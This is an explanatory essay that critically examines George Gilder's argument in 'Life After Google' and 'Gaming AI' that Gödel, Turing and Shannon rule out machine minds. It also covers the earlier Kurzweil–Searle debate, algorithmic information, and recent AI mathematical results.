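# George Gilder's "Life After Google" and its case against machine superintelligence

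## The book, its author and the earlier debate with Ray Kurzweil

*Life After Google* is a book by the American writer George Gilder, published by Regnery in 2018. Gilder argues that Google runs on a "system of the world", a phrase he took from the novelist Neal Stephenson and uses for a combined theory of knowledge, technology and money that shapes an era. Newton's system joined physics to a currency backed by gold. Google's, as Gilder describes it, joins big data and artificial intelligence to free services funded by advertising, and rests on the belief that computation can match and then surpass the human mind. Gilder argues that the mathematics of Gödel, Turing and Shannon disproves this belief, and that Google will fail because of it. He expects a decentralised economy, which he calls the "cryptocosm", to follow. It would run on blockchains, which are shared records that many computers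 keep and that are hard to alter.

The book takes its title from its economic forecast, but its main point may be its claim about minds. David Gerard reads it that way in his hostile review, *Creationism on the Blockchain*, and notes that Gilder confirmed this in an interview with the website WND.

Gilder, born in 1939, made his name with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a best-selling case for supply-side economics, which looks to producers and low taxes for growth. He writes in *Life After Google* of "the centrality of knowledge and learning in capitalism", so he thinks a company that treats the mind as a kind of calculation gets both economics and philosophy wrong.

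Gilder's record as a technology forecaster is mixed. In *Life After Television* (1990) he predicted that networked computers would displace broadcast television, and in the 1994 edition he wrote that the most common personal computer of the next decade would be a digital cellular phone that could recognise speech and navigate streets. This was a good description of a smartphone, years in advance. He then became an enthusiast for fibre optics and unlimited bandwidth, and subscribers to his newsletter joined him in buying telecom shares. They and Gilder lost heavily when the bubble burst. Gerard, who shares none of Gilder's politics, thinks his main error there was again timing.

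Gilder also co-founded the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank that promotes intelligent design, the claim that living things are the work of a rational agent rather than natural processes. The institute opposes materialism, the view that mind depends on nothing beyond physical matter and its processes. It published the first version of the dispute sixteen years before *Life After Google*, so this background explains where Gilder's mathematical argument came from, but the argument has to be judged on its own merits.

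### What Kurzweil and Page believe

The opponent in that first dispute was Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built the first reading machine for the blind and worked on speech recognition. His central idea, the "law of accelerating returns", is that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. He sees Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power per dollar, as part of a longer trend. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion hosted by an intelligent-design society, Kurzweil called it the fifth stage in the growth of computing, each stage relying on a different technology. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors, until then a niche product, replaced them. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips in the same way. In a text circulated on a mailing list as *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI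 page*, Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he wrote.

Critics often took computing power to be Kurzweil's whole case. He complained about this in a 1999 letter to The New York Review of Books, where he called computing power necessary but not sufficient. His main thesis was that engineers would learn how to organise that power by working out how the brain does it. In the chat he gave a reason to think this was manageable. A brain has around 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them, yet the human genome compresses to about 24 million bytes, and Kurzweil assigned half of that to the brain. Twelve million bytes is about 10⁸ bits, or one bit for every million connections. That is too little to specify each connection, so the genome must hold a fairly short recipe for a system that wires itself semi-randomly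 and then learns. Engineers might find a recipe of that size.

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029, followed by the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and transforms life. He expects people to merge with the machines rather than face them as a rival species. At a 2019 conference, he forecast that this would happen by 2045, according to Mind Matters, a Discovery Institute site. He has since repeated his predictions, including mind uploading, in a *Wired* article that prompted Word on Fire's *No, Ray Kurzweil Is Not Right (Again)* (2024), a Catholic critique.

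Kurzweil joined Google in 2012, which partly explains why Gilder could treat an old debating opponent and a large company as sharing the same beliefs. Gilder also has in mind Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who has published little on the subject. In an interview in 2000, Page described artificial intelligence as the ultimate version of Google, a search engine that would understand everything on the web and know exactly what the user wanted. He took a more sweeping view at a party that the physicist Max Tegmark witnessed and describes in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page argued to Elon Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds go free, the outcome will almost certainly be good. He considered Musk's worries "speciesist". Page's view differs somewhat from Kurzweil's because it does not depend on humans merging with machines.

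### From a conference panel to a book

Gilder hosted an annual technology conference called Telecosm. At the September 1998 meeting in Lake Tahoe, Kurzweil presented the ideas of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which came out a few months later. A panel of critics responded. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher in the intelligent design movement, recalls in Mind Matters' *Are We Spiritual Machines?* that he moderated the discussion, although the later book includes him among the critics.

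The Discovery Institute published the result in 2002 as *Are We Spiritual Machines? Ray Kurzweil vs. the Critics of Strong AI*. ISCID and a catalogue record for Ray, Gilder and colleagues (2002) both name Jay Richards, a philosopher who was then a programme director at the institute, as the editor. The catalogue record lists Gilder among the contributors, and he and Richards wrote the introduction together. "Strong AI" in the subtitle means the view that a suitable computation would be conscious and have a mind, which is a separate question from whether it would be useful or dangerous.

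### Searle and the Chinese Room

The best-known critic was John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, who had attacked strong AI since 1980 with a thought experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man uses the rules to match the shapes and copy out others, and hands back answers that would satisfy a native speaker. He has rules for handling the symbols (syntax) but no grasp of what they mean (semantics). Searle argues that a computer does nothing more than the man does, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

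Searle's chapter grew out of his review of Kurzweil's book in The New York Review of Books in April 1999. There he adapted his Chinese Room argument into a "Chess Room". IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second, gave each final position a score and picked the move that led to the highest score. A person who did not know chess could follow the same rules with pencil and paper and win without knowing that he was playing a game. Searle thought Kurzweil had confused simulating a process with duplicating it, and pointed out that even a perfect computer model of the stomach would not digest a pizza. Neural networks, the brain-inspired programs from which today's language models descend, did not change his view, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

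Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers "both can and will do everything" Kurzweil says. His Chinese Room argument addresses whether such a machine would have a mind and whether anyone should want to be uploaded into one. It is therefore not an argument against superintelligence, if that word means a machine much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Kurzweil's main reply was that Searle had looked for the understanding in the wrong place. He argued that the man is only the central processing unit, and that if the answers really are that good, the understanding belongs to the whole system, which includes the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," Kurzweil wrote in his letter to The New York Review of Books. He added that the image of a man with a rule book hides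 the scale of the task, since the program would have to be as complex as a brain and the man would need millions of years to run it.

Searle answered that scale is irrelevant. If the man cannot get from symbols to meanings, neither can the room, which contains only more symbols. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Searle himself believes that a brain understands English while no single neuron does. He therefore needs a reason why neurons can add up to understanding and symbol-handling steps cannot. Kurzweil pressed this point in the longer reply he wrote for the 2002 book, from which Amara Angelica (2001) posted excerpts in advance. Searle had said that a computer succeeds by manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it. Kurzweil replaced the symbols with neurotransmitter levels, which turned the statement into a description of a brain. By Searle's reasoning, the brain would then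 understand nothing either.

Searle replied that we know brains cause consciousness through specific biological mechanisms, and that we know nothing similar about programs. He said hardware made of some other chemistry might also be conscious if it had the same causal powers as the brain. But he could not say which powers those are. Until somebody can, all we can conclude from his test about any particular machine is his claim that its program alone is not enough to make it conscious.

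Searle did better on the pizza. Kurzweil had replied that a well-designed artificial stomach would digest it, and that he wanted a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain rather than a simulation or a copy. He gave implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease as early examples. Searle asked what the re-creation would be equivalent at. His pocket calculator, he said, is equivalent to him at producing the answers to sums, but not at producing the conscious thoughts that go with doing them. Kurzweil's example also sits awkwardly with his earlier claim that people will become software, because an implant that takes over the work of nerve tissue is hardware doing a physical job.

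Searle and Kurzweil were closer on consciousness than their tone suggests. Searle admitted that he could not prove a computer is not conscious, just as he could not prove that his chair is not. Kurzweil told the ISCID audience that there is a barrier between objective measurement and subjective experience, but that people would come to accept machines as conscious anyway, which he called "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one". Neither man proposed an experiment that would have settled whether a machine is conscious.

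### The other critics and the editors' diagnosis

Michael Denton, a biochemist, argued that organisms are not machines, because the parts and the whole of a living thing shape one another. One of his examples was protein folding, which Dembski cites in *The Primacy of the First Person* as a case where a complex system has properties that nobody can infer by examining its parts one by one.

The zoologist Thomas Ray raised a different objection in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*. He argued that copying a human brain into silicon is a mistake because the brain is a chemical organ, whose signals include gases and hormones drifting between cells, and metal has different properties. He thought a digital intelligence, if one ever came, would be alien and might have to evolve in "wildlife reserves" of spare computing time. He also doubted that people could manage software with billions of lines, but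 he overlooked the approach engineers took, which was to train large networks on data rather than scan a brain or write out the behaviour by hand. Ray was right that copying the brain was unnecessary, and Kurzweil was right about self-organising pattern recognition.

Dembski's contribution is the closest to Gilder's later book. In *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (First Things, 1999), the essay behind his chapter, he defined a machine as a system fully characterised by its physical parts and their motions. Replacing any part with an identical one changes nothing, so he argued that a machine's history doesn't matter to what it is, and that any spirituality it had would be a poor one, with no room for a God who acts on it from outside. In a July 2002 reply to Kurzweil, who reduces minds to patterns, Dembski argued that patterns need somebody to interpret them, as a book needs a reader, and that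 the brain is the book. Kurzweil had joked that he would like to know where to get some of this extra-material stuff, and Dembski answered that the "I" who was asking is the stuff. The reply is neat, but it assumes a reader separate from the text, which is the point in dispute. Dembski's other evidence was that he had yet to see a program understand language better than a three-year-old, and programs now do.

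In their introduction, Gilder and Richards trace the whole dispute to materialism. They argue that if matter is all there is, the brain is a computer made of flesh and a better one will eventually be built, but that Kurzweil's forecast loses its foundation if materialism is false. They also call his vision a substitute for religion, with uploading in place of eternal life. Their explanation of the dispute fits Dembski well but Searle and Ray badly, because Searle holds that neurobiology causes consciousness and Ray that it arises from the interactions of matter and energy. Half of the critics in the book therefore rejected Kurzweil's conclusions without giving up a physical account of the mind. Mind Matters' *Jay Richards* (2019) reports that Richards kept his view at a 2019 conference where Kurzweil was again a speaker. He granted that the picture of computers taking over was arresting but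 classed it as fiction, along with Skynet, the hostile network of the *Terminator* films.

Even so, the two editors, Gilder and Richards, preferred Kurzweil's position to that of Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and another guest at the 1998 conference. Joy talked to Kurzweil in the hotel bar, and in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his alarm about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology to that day. He concluded that researchers should give up the most dangerous technologies. Kurzweil rejected that remedy, as did Gilder and Richards, although Kurzweil usually found himself defending Joy against experts who thought the dangers technically impossible. Rejecting a ban on robotics looks easy for anyone who thinks that machines can never acquire minds. The choice is harder for the other technologies on Joy's list, since an engineered virus or a self-copying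 device could do harm without a mind.

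## Do Gödel, Turing and Shannon rule out a machine mind?

Gilder places his mathematical argument within a history of "systems of the world". Newton's was a closed system in which the same inputs always produce the same results. Gilder told the Hoover Institution (2018) that Newton believed in free will, but that his physics implied a deterministic world. In September 1930 the logician Kurt Gödel announced in Königsberg that formal systems leave some mathematical questions open, and Gilder thinks this refuted determinism for good. He argues that Google then revived determinism by assuming it can predict everything with enough data.

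David Hilbert, the most influential mathematician of the time, wanted axioms that would settle every mathematical question and a proof that they would never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed that this hope could not be met. Hilbert's programme was meant to secure mathematics and did not involve forecasting events, though Gilder describes it as a dream of predicting the entire future from the past.

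A deterministic system can also raise questions that no general method answers. Every step a computer takes follows from the one before, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody wrote a tester that could. A second program could run the tester on its own text, then loop forever if the tester predicted it would stop, and stop if the tester predicted it would loop. The tester would be wrong about that program, so no such tester can exist. Gödel and Turing therefore found limits on what rules can decide, but those limits are not evidence against determinism.

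Gilder's account of Google has a similar problem. He argues that the company expects to find truth by processing all the world's data centrally, which makes it a duty to gather the data "into one fold with one shepherd". *The Prophet of Google's Doom*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes the passage. One of Gilder's main technical examples is PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, which Gerard quotes him calling the most influential Markov chain in use. In a Markov chain, the next state is random, with odds that depend only on the present state. PageRank models a reader who clicks on links at random, and ranks each page by the share of time that reader would spend there. A random process is a strange example of determinism. Gilder's real complaint seems to be that neither chance nor necessity leaves room for a free creative act.

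Gilder also describes Google's outlook in religious terms. *Life After Google* refers to an "AI priesthood" (quoted in a review by Swiss America, a gold dealer) and a "materialist superstition", which reappears in his short book *Gaming AI* (2020). The word "cult" comes at least partly from his admirers. On Mind Matters, *Why AI Geniuses Think They Can Create True Thinking Machines* (2020) refers to "the AI cult", and *George Gilder* uses "utopian cult" while introducing a National Review article on the book. Gilder himself writes of "a cult of the commons", but by that he means open-source software.

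In interviews Gilder prefers "eschaton", the theological term for the final event of history. He told the television host Mark Levin that Marx's great mistake was to think nineteenth-century industry had solved the problem of production for good, so that only distribution remained (Mind Matters, *George Gilder explains what's wrong with "Google Marxism"*, 2018). He says Google repeats the mistake with AI and expects most people to retire to beaches on a guaranteed income, which he calls neo-Marxism. Gerard objects that nobody else treats this as the defining point of Marxism. The charge also fits Kurzweil badly, since under his law of accelerating returns invention speeds up. It fits I. J. Good better. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, wrote in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, but he expected the machines to go on inventing. The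 eschaton charge therefore depends on whether machines can invent, which Gilder thinks mathematics has already settled.

### The argument

The argument runs through the book and the interviews, and Gilder restates much of it in *Gaming AI*. It has five steps:

1. Every logical system depends on propositions that it cannot prove.
2. A computer is a logical system.
3. A computer therefore needs an "oracle" outside it, and that oracle is a human mind.
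4. Information is surprise, and a deterministic machine cannot produce surprise.
5. Consciousness produces thought, so a machine without consciousness cannot think, however fast it runs.

Gilder names Gödel, Turing and Shannon as his authorities, but Turing and Shannon both thought that engineers could build a machine that would act like a human brain, as Mind Matters notes in its account of *Gaming AI*. Gilder could still be right, since people can miss the consequences of their own theorems, but he has to show how his conclusion follows from their work.

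### What Gödel proved

Gödel's incompleteness theorems are about formal systems, which have a precise language, axioms that a program could list, and mechanical rules for deriving one statement from others. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The first theorem, in its modern form, is that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor refute. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

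To show this, Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Gilder rightly sees this as an anticipation of software. Gödel then built a sentence, usually called G, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it would prove a falsehood about its own proofs, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do. So G has no proof and is therefore true.

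Gilder is wrong to say "every" in his first step, because the theorem does not apply to some weaker systems. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and Alfred Tarski later proved the same for elementary geometry. "Depends on" is also misleading. A formal system depends on its axioms, and it can prove each axiom in one line by stating it. The system leaves G undecided and works without an answer. The closest true claim is that people have reason to trust a system only if they think it is consistent, and its own proofs cannot establish that.

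Sympathetic reviewers have stretched the theorem further. In *Big Tech Is Sowing The Seeds Of Its Own Destruction*, a review in The Federalist, the novelist Tony Daniel writes that Gödel showed every logical system must contain premises from outside it. Mathematicians can add G to a system as a new axiom, but they don't have to, and if they do, the larger system has a new undecided sentence of its own.

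Gerard mainly objects to applying the theorem outside mathematics at all. He relies on the logician Torkel Franzén, who pointed out that human thought has no formally defined language, axioms or rules of inference, so the theorem cannot apply to it. Gerard's own summary of Gödel is loose, though this doesn't affect his objection. He writes that nobody can know which of the unproven statements are true, but a stronger system often settles the matter. Set theory, for example, proves Goodstein's theorem, a statement about sequences of whole numbers that the standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove.

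Franzén's point concerns minds, and computers are a harder case because they do follow exact rules. A program that lists the theorems of arithmetic is a formal system in Gödel's sense, so if it is consistent, it will miss some truths. But a program that guesses, weighs evidence and sometimes contradicts itself is not a consistent system, even though its circuits obey rules just as strict, so the theorem does not limit it in the same way. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that a machine which has to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. No program can answer every question of arithmetic correctly, but this would separate machines from people only if people could do so.

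### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to show that human minds can always do better than any given machine. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), he supposed that some machine is a complete model of a human mind. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that we can see G is true by following Gödel's reasoning, so the machine is not a complete model. He held that the same argument works against any other machine proposed as a model. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and suggested that the brain uses physical processes no computer can imitate.

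This argument is much more careful than Gilder's version because it is specific about what the mind can do and the machine cannot. Its weak point is the claim that we can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, we would have to know that the machine is consistent. We may feel sure of that for a short list of axioms, but nobody could check it for a program as complicated as a human mind, and our own beliefs are not obviously consistent either.

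Turing had given a shorter answer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but pointed out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. People often give wrong answers too. And someone who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has beaten only that machine, since another may answer it correctly.

Gödel was more sympathetic to Gilder's conclusion than Turing was, but he didn't think he had proved it. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded from his theorems that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind can ever solve. He favoured the first option but never found the proof of it that Gilder's argument needs.

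### Two meanings of "oracle"

Turing introduced oracles in his 1939 paper *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. An oracle is a hypothetical device that an ordinary computing machine can consult for answers that no machine can compute, such as whether an arbitrary program will stop. Turing specified only that the device could not be a machine. He wanted to study which problems would remain unsolvable even with an oracle, and he did not suggest that ordinary computers need one.

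Gilder uses "oracle" to mean whoever programs the machine. *Gilder, George*, Investing by the Books' review of *Gaming AI*, attributes this meaning to Turing, saying that all systems need an external programmer, which Turing called an oracle. But a programmer supplies a finite text, which other programs can also do, as compilers have since the 1950s. To be an oracle in Turing's sense, a programmer would have to answer uncomputable questions reliably. Programmers cannot do this even for their own code, which is one reason software hangs.

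Gilder can still point out that people built the first computers, but that doesn't limit what computers can do. For example, a programmer can write a chess program without being able to beat it.

### Surprise, randomness and entropy

Gilder relies most on Shannon in his interviews. "Machines can't be minds," he told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks that the economist David Henderson quoted with approval at Econlib. Gilder argued that information is surprise, that creativity is always surprising, and that a surprise in a machine is a breakdown.

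In 1948 Shannon, then at Bell Labs, gave surprise a number. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more. The entropy of a source is the average over its outcomes:

*H* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

A fair coin gives 1 bit of information per toss. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads carries only about 0.15 bits because it is expected, while tails carries about 3.32. The average, called the coin's entropy, is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits per toss. Entropy is higher for more random coins, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

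Gilder told the Hoover Institution the reverse. He said that Google's engineers simulate creativity by introducing randomness, and that "randomness is minus information". He would be right about noise on a line. If someone sends the results of fair coin tosses down a wire that flips one digit in ten at random, the noise destroys about 0.47 of the one bit in each toss, and the receiver learns only about 0.53 bits. But a program that uses random numbers to vary its guesses isn't transmitting a message that they could corrupt. The random numbers give it more possibilities to try, and a separate test can pick out the good ones.

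Entropy is a poor measure of creativity. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, and a page of random letters has more entropy than a page of Shakespeare. Yet Gilder groups creativity with "information entropy of surprise" and contrasts them with determinism and decline, in a passage quoted in English Plus' *Life After Google*.

Surprise also depends on what the observer knows, so a deterministic machine can surprise anyone who has not worked out what it will do. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines surprised him all the time. Commenters on Garreth Bloor's favourable review of the book at Econlib made similar points. One asked whether there was no surprise in the moves of AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. Another thought that Gilder could never have done any debugging. When a program has a bug, the machine can follow its instructions exactly and still surprise the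 programmer, so "breakdown" is the wrong word for that kind of surprise.

If, as Gilder argues, determined processes cannot create and random ones only subtract, human creativity must be neither determined nor random. In the book, he attributes it to a higher consciousness, which people call God, that gives human creators room to originate surprising things. He may be right, but nothing in Shannon's theory supports this claim.

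### Algorithmic information and the proofs of 2026

Gilder could draw a better argument from the work of Gregory Chaitin, whom he credits with translating Gödel into modern terms. In the 1960s Chaitin and the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov independently defined the information in a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program prints them, so they contain very little information in this sense. For a million digits rolled on a fair ten-sided die, there is almost certainly no such program much shorter than the digits themselves.

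Write *K*(*x*) for the information in a string *x*. If a deterministic program of length *p* turns an input *x* into an output *y*, then

*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *p* + *c*

where *c* is a small constant that depends on the programming language. The output cannot contain more information than the program and its input, apart from that constant. Chaitin derived his own incompleteness theorem from similar reasoning: a consistent formal system with *N* bits of axioms cannot prove that any particular string contains much more than *N* bits. So Gilder's claim has a precise version that is true. A closed, deterministic machine adds almost no algorithmic information to what people put into it.

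This does not stop a machine from discovering things, because the axioms already imply the proof. A short program could check every possible proof in order of length and stop at the first one that ends in the desired theorem. That proof therefore contains almost no information beyond the axioms and the theorem, however brilliant it looks. But the program might run for longer than the age of the universe. Kolmogorov's measure ignores running time, and finding a proof in a reasonable time is most of what mathematicians mean by discovery.

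The same inequality applies to proofs by people. Andrew Wiles added almost no algorithmic information when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, yet people still consider his proof a discovery. Turing noticed the underlying mistake in 1950. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that once a mind knows a fact, it also knows all the consequences, and so they see no merit in working them out.

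By late 2026 machines were working out consequences that had defeated people for decades. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers by formulas that differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant can be computed quickly, but the theorem rules out any method for the permanent in which the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in his November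 post *VP ≠ VNP*.

Gilder could answer that these models learned from human writing, so their information came from human minds. Much of it did, but mathematicians also learn from other people's papers, and neither they nor the models could have copied a proof that nobody had written.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a statement of 11 September 2026 by 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, offers Gilder a more useful defence. The signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics, and that companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Gilder could therefore accept the proofs and still deny that the machines understand them. He would then have to stop saying that machines cannot create anything new, and rest his case on consciousness.

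### Does consciousness come first?

Gilder told the Hoover Institution that "Consciousness produces thinking," not the reverse. He thinks the whole field misses this. He called Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* a brilliant account of how to make a good speech recogniser, but said it treats consciousness as a by-product of computation that will appear once machines are fast enough.

Gilder is right that speed alone does not explain consciousness, and Searle's Chinese Room makes a related point about programs. But none of the theorems above is about consciousness, so the claim that consciousness must come before thought needs other support. Some evidence from human thinking points the other way. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described how the solution to a problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, while he was thinking about something else, and he credited long unconscious work. Gilder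 could reply that Poincaré was conscious and had studied the problem beforehand, which is true but doesn't show that consciousness produced the solution.

In the book, Gilder writes that a machine "by definition lacks consciousness" because it belongs to a determinist order and cannot surprise or be surprised. Gerard replies that this defines consciousness as whatever a machine cannot have. Gilder also says, more concretely, that consciousness depends on faith, "the ability to act without full knowledge". Poker programs do this when they bet without seeing the other players' cards. Gilder presumably means something richer by faith, but he would have to say what it is before anyone could check whether a machine has it.

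## Gaming AI: can a machine that does not think outperform or endanger people?

Gilder believes that machines cannot think, and therefore that nobody needs to fear them. *Life After Google* has a chapter on a meeting of people who disagreed, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark helped to found, held in January 2017 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AI researchers, philosophers and entrepreneurs discussed the benefits and dangers of advanced AI. In a Forbes interview that Mind Matters excerpted, Gilder called the meeting "a kind of intellectual nervous breakdown". He said Google's people had gone there to announce that the biggest threat to human survival was a technology they were creating themselves.

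The meeting was more varied than that. Kurzweil, who looks forward to superintelligence, sat on the meeting's panel on the subject. The participants also drew up 23 principles, which cover privacy and research funding as well as catastrophic risk. In one, they advise against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because experts do not agree on those limits.

Gilder makes a strong assumption of this kind. He told the Hoover Institution that the people at Asilomar "forgot Gödel". The interviewer quoted Henry Kissinger, once Gilder's tutor at Harvard, who had just written about a world relying on machines without ethical norms. Gilder replied that Kissinger was a great man who had absorbed Google's system of the world, and that AI was still a tool. But he granted that an abacus or a calculator beats the human mind "in certain functions". Gödel's theorem does not establish which functions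 those are or whether any of them are dangerous.

### Games and the world outside them

*Gaming AI*, published by the Discovery Institute, has a better argument, about the kinds of problem machines can solve. Gilder starts from Go, the board game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A stone on a Go board does not stand for anything else. In games "the maps and the territories, are the same thing", Gilder told the computer engineer Robert Marks in Mind Matters' *Why Is AI a Key Battleground in Philosophy and Religion?* (2020), so a fast enough program will beat any person. Outside games, he argues, words, equations and computer code are labels that human minds have to apply to reality.

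Gilder takes the theory behind this from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914). Peirce held that meaning involves a sign, the object it stands for, and an "interpretant" that connects the two. Mind Matters' *Why AI Geniuses Haven’t Created True Thinking Machines* (2020) gives the example of a carton of eggs. The eggs are the object and the number 12 is the sign, but 12 doesn't refer to the eggs until somebody connects them. Gilder thinks only a conscious mind can do this. Without one, he writes, "the gap fills up with noise", by which he means bias, ideology and hidden assumptions.

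In a 1908 letter, Peirce defined the interpretant as the effect that a sign has "upon a person", but explained that he had added those words only because he despaired of getting his broader conception across. His theory therefore leaves open whether a machine could supply the interpretant.

Gilder's own example also weakens his argument. He writes that without an interpretant there is no strategy in Go, no winning or losing, and no game. On his account AlphaGo has no interpretant, yet it beat Lee four games to one, much as the man in Searle's Chess Room wins without understanding chess. Lacking an interpretant may limit what a machine understands without making it play any worse.

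Proteins are a harder case for Gilder. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, a process Michael Denton cited in the 2002 debate. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape from a string of letters representing the amino acids, so the symbols and the physical object are clearly different things. Gilder discussed an early version in his report on the 2019 COSM conference and concluded that computers can explore "any deterministic regime at gigahertz speeds". Two DeepMind scientists later shared a Nobel Prize for their work on AlphaFold. If Gilder counts a problem as deterministic once a machine has solved it, nobody can use his rule to predict which problems machines will fail to solve.

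### Worms, brains and watts

Gilder lists six assumptions that he thinks believers in the singularity share. One, the "modelling assumption", is that a computer can deterministically model a brain. His counterexample is the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose brain map of about 300 neurons and 7,000 connections took biologists ten years to complete. Mind Matters' *Maps Are Not Territories and Reality Needn’t Follow Our Rules* (2020) quotes a passage from the book in which Anthony Stretton, who has studied worm nervous systems for four decades, tells Gilder that in many ways he "knew" more about the worm's brain when he started.

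Gilder calls this Stretton's paradox. Marks searched for the term without success, so he asked Gilder to explain it, and Mind Matters published the exchange in *Stretton's Paradox* (2020). Gilder credits Stretton with the first full map of the worm's connections, although John White and colleagues at Cambridge published it in 1986. Stretton's university page, which the same article quotes, is about a different worm, *Ascaris*. According to that page, wiring is not enough because neurons also release chemicals that change how other neurons behave, and each chemical affects a different set of them. Thomas Ray gives a similar reason.

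This is good evidence that copying the brain's connections alone is not enough to upload a person. Such maps can still be useful. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a simple simulation from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. The paradox also has little bearing on AI systems that do not copy a brain. Gilder writes in the book that a map of every link in a computer would not explain its messages either. Engineers have a complete list of the connections in a large neural network and cannot read from it what the network has learned, but they can still use the network.

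Gilder also compares one brain with the whole internet in Mind Matters' *Has the Singularity Been Called Off?* He says a map of the internet's connections took about a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), and a map of one brain's connections would take about the same. The brain runs on 12 to 14 watts, while the internet uses gigawatts.

Gilder's zettabyte seems to be the size of the images needed to map a brain's connections, rather than of the map itself. Researchers at Harvard and Google collected 1.4 petabytes of data when they imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex with electron microscopes. A brain has more than a million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it this way would produce over a zettabyte. A list of the connections would be much smaller. Identifying one of 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so recording which two neurons a connection joins takes about 74 bits, or roughly 10 bytes. Listing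 10¹⁴ connections would therefore take about 10¹⁵ bytes, a millionth of Gilder's figure.

Gilder's figure for the brain's power use is right to within a few watts, but he misuses the comparison with machines. He told the Hoover Institution that when Garry Kasparov played "Big Blue", the machine was using "essentially gigawatts of energy" from big cloud data centres. He meant Deep Blue, which filled two cabinets with 30 main processors and 480 special chess chips. A gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear reactor. Deep Blue would have drawn some tens of kilowatts at most, so Gilder is wrong by a factor of at least ten thousand. Deep Blue could not have relied on Google's data centres either, because the match took place in 1997, a year before Google was founded.

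A chess program has since won a tournament using less power than a human brain. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, finished first in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, against Deep Blue's 200 million, which counts against Gilder's description to Forbes of Google's progress as "the same intelligence just accelerated". Go provides similar evidence. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 of Google's specialised chips where the older program had used 48.

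Energy matters for today's large models, whose data centres can need as much power as a city. But a data centre serves many people at once. If a gigawatt serves a hundred million users, each accounts for ten watts. The power bill affects what a machine's work costs and how many copies a company can run, but a machine that is expensive to run can still do a job better than a person.

### Big data and a repeatable world

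Gilder attacks what he calls the "big data assumption", that a bigger dataset is always better, with no diminishing returns. Mind Matters supports him with examples from the economist Gary Smith. A large enough search will find accidental patterns, in which Google queries for the word "debt" seem to predict stock prices, or a mother's breakfast cereal seems to predict the sex of her baby. Anyone who tests 10,000 unrelated quantities against the stock market, with a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive each time, should expect about 500 false discoveries.

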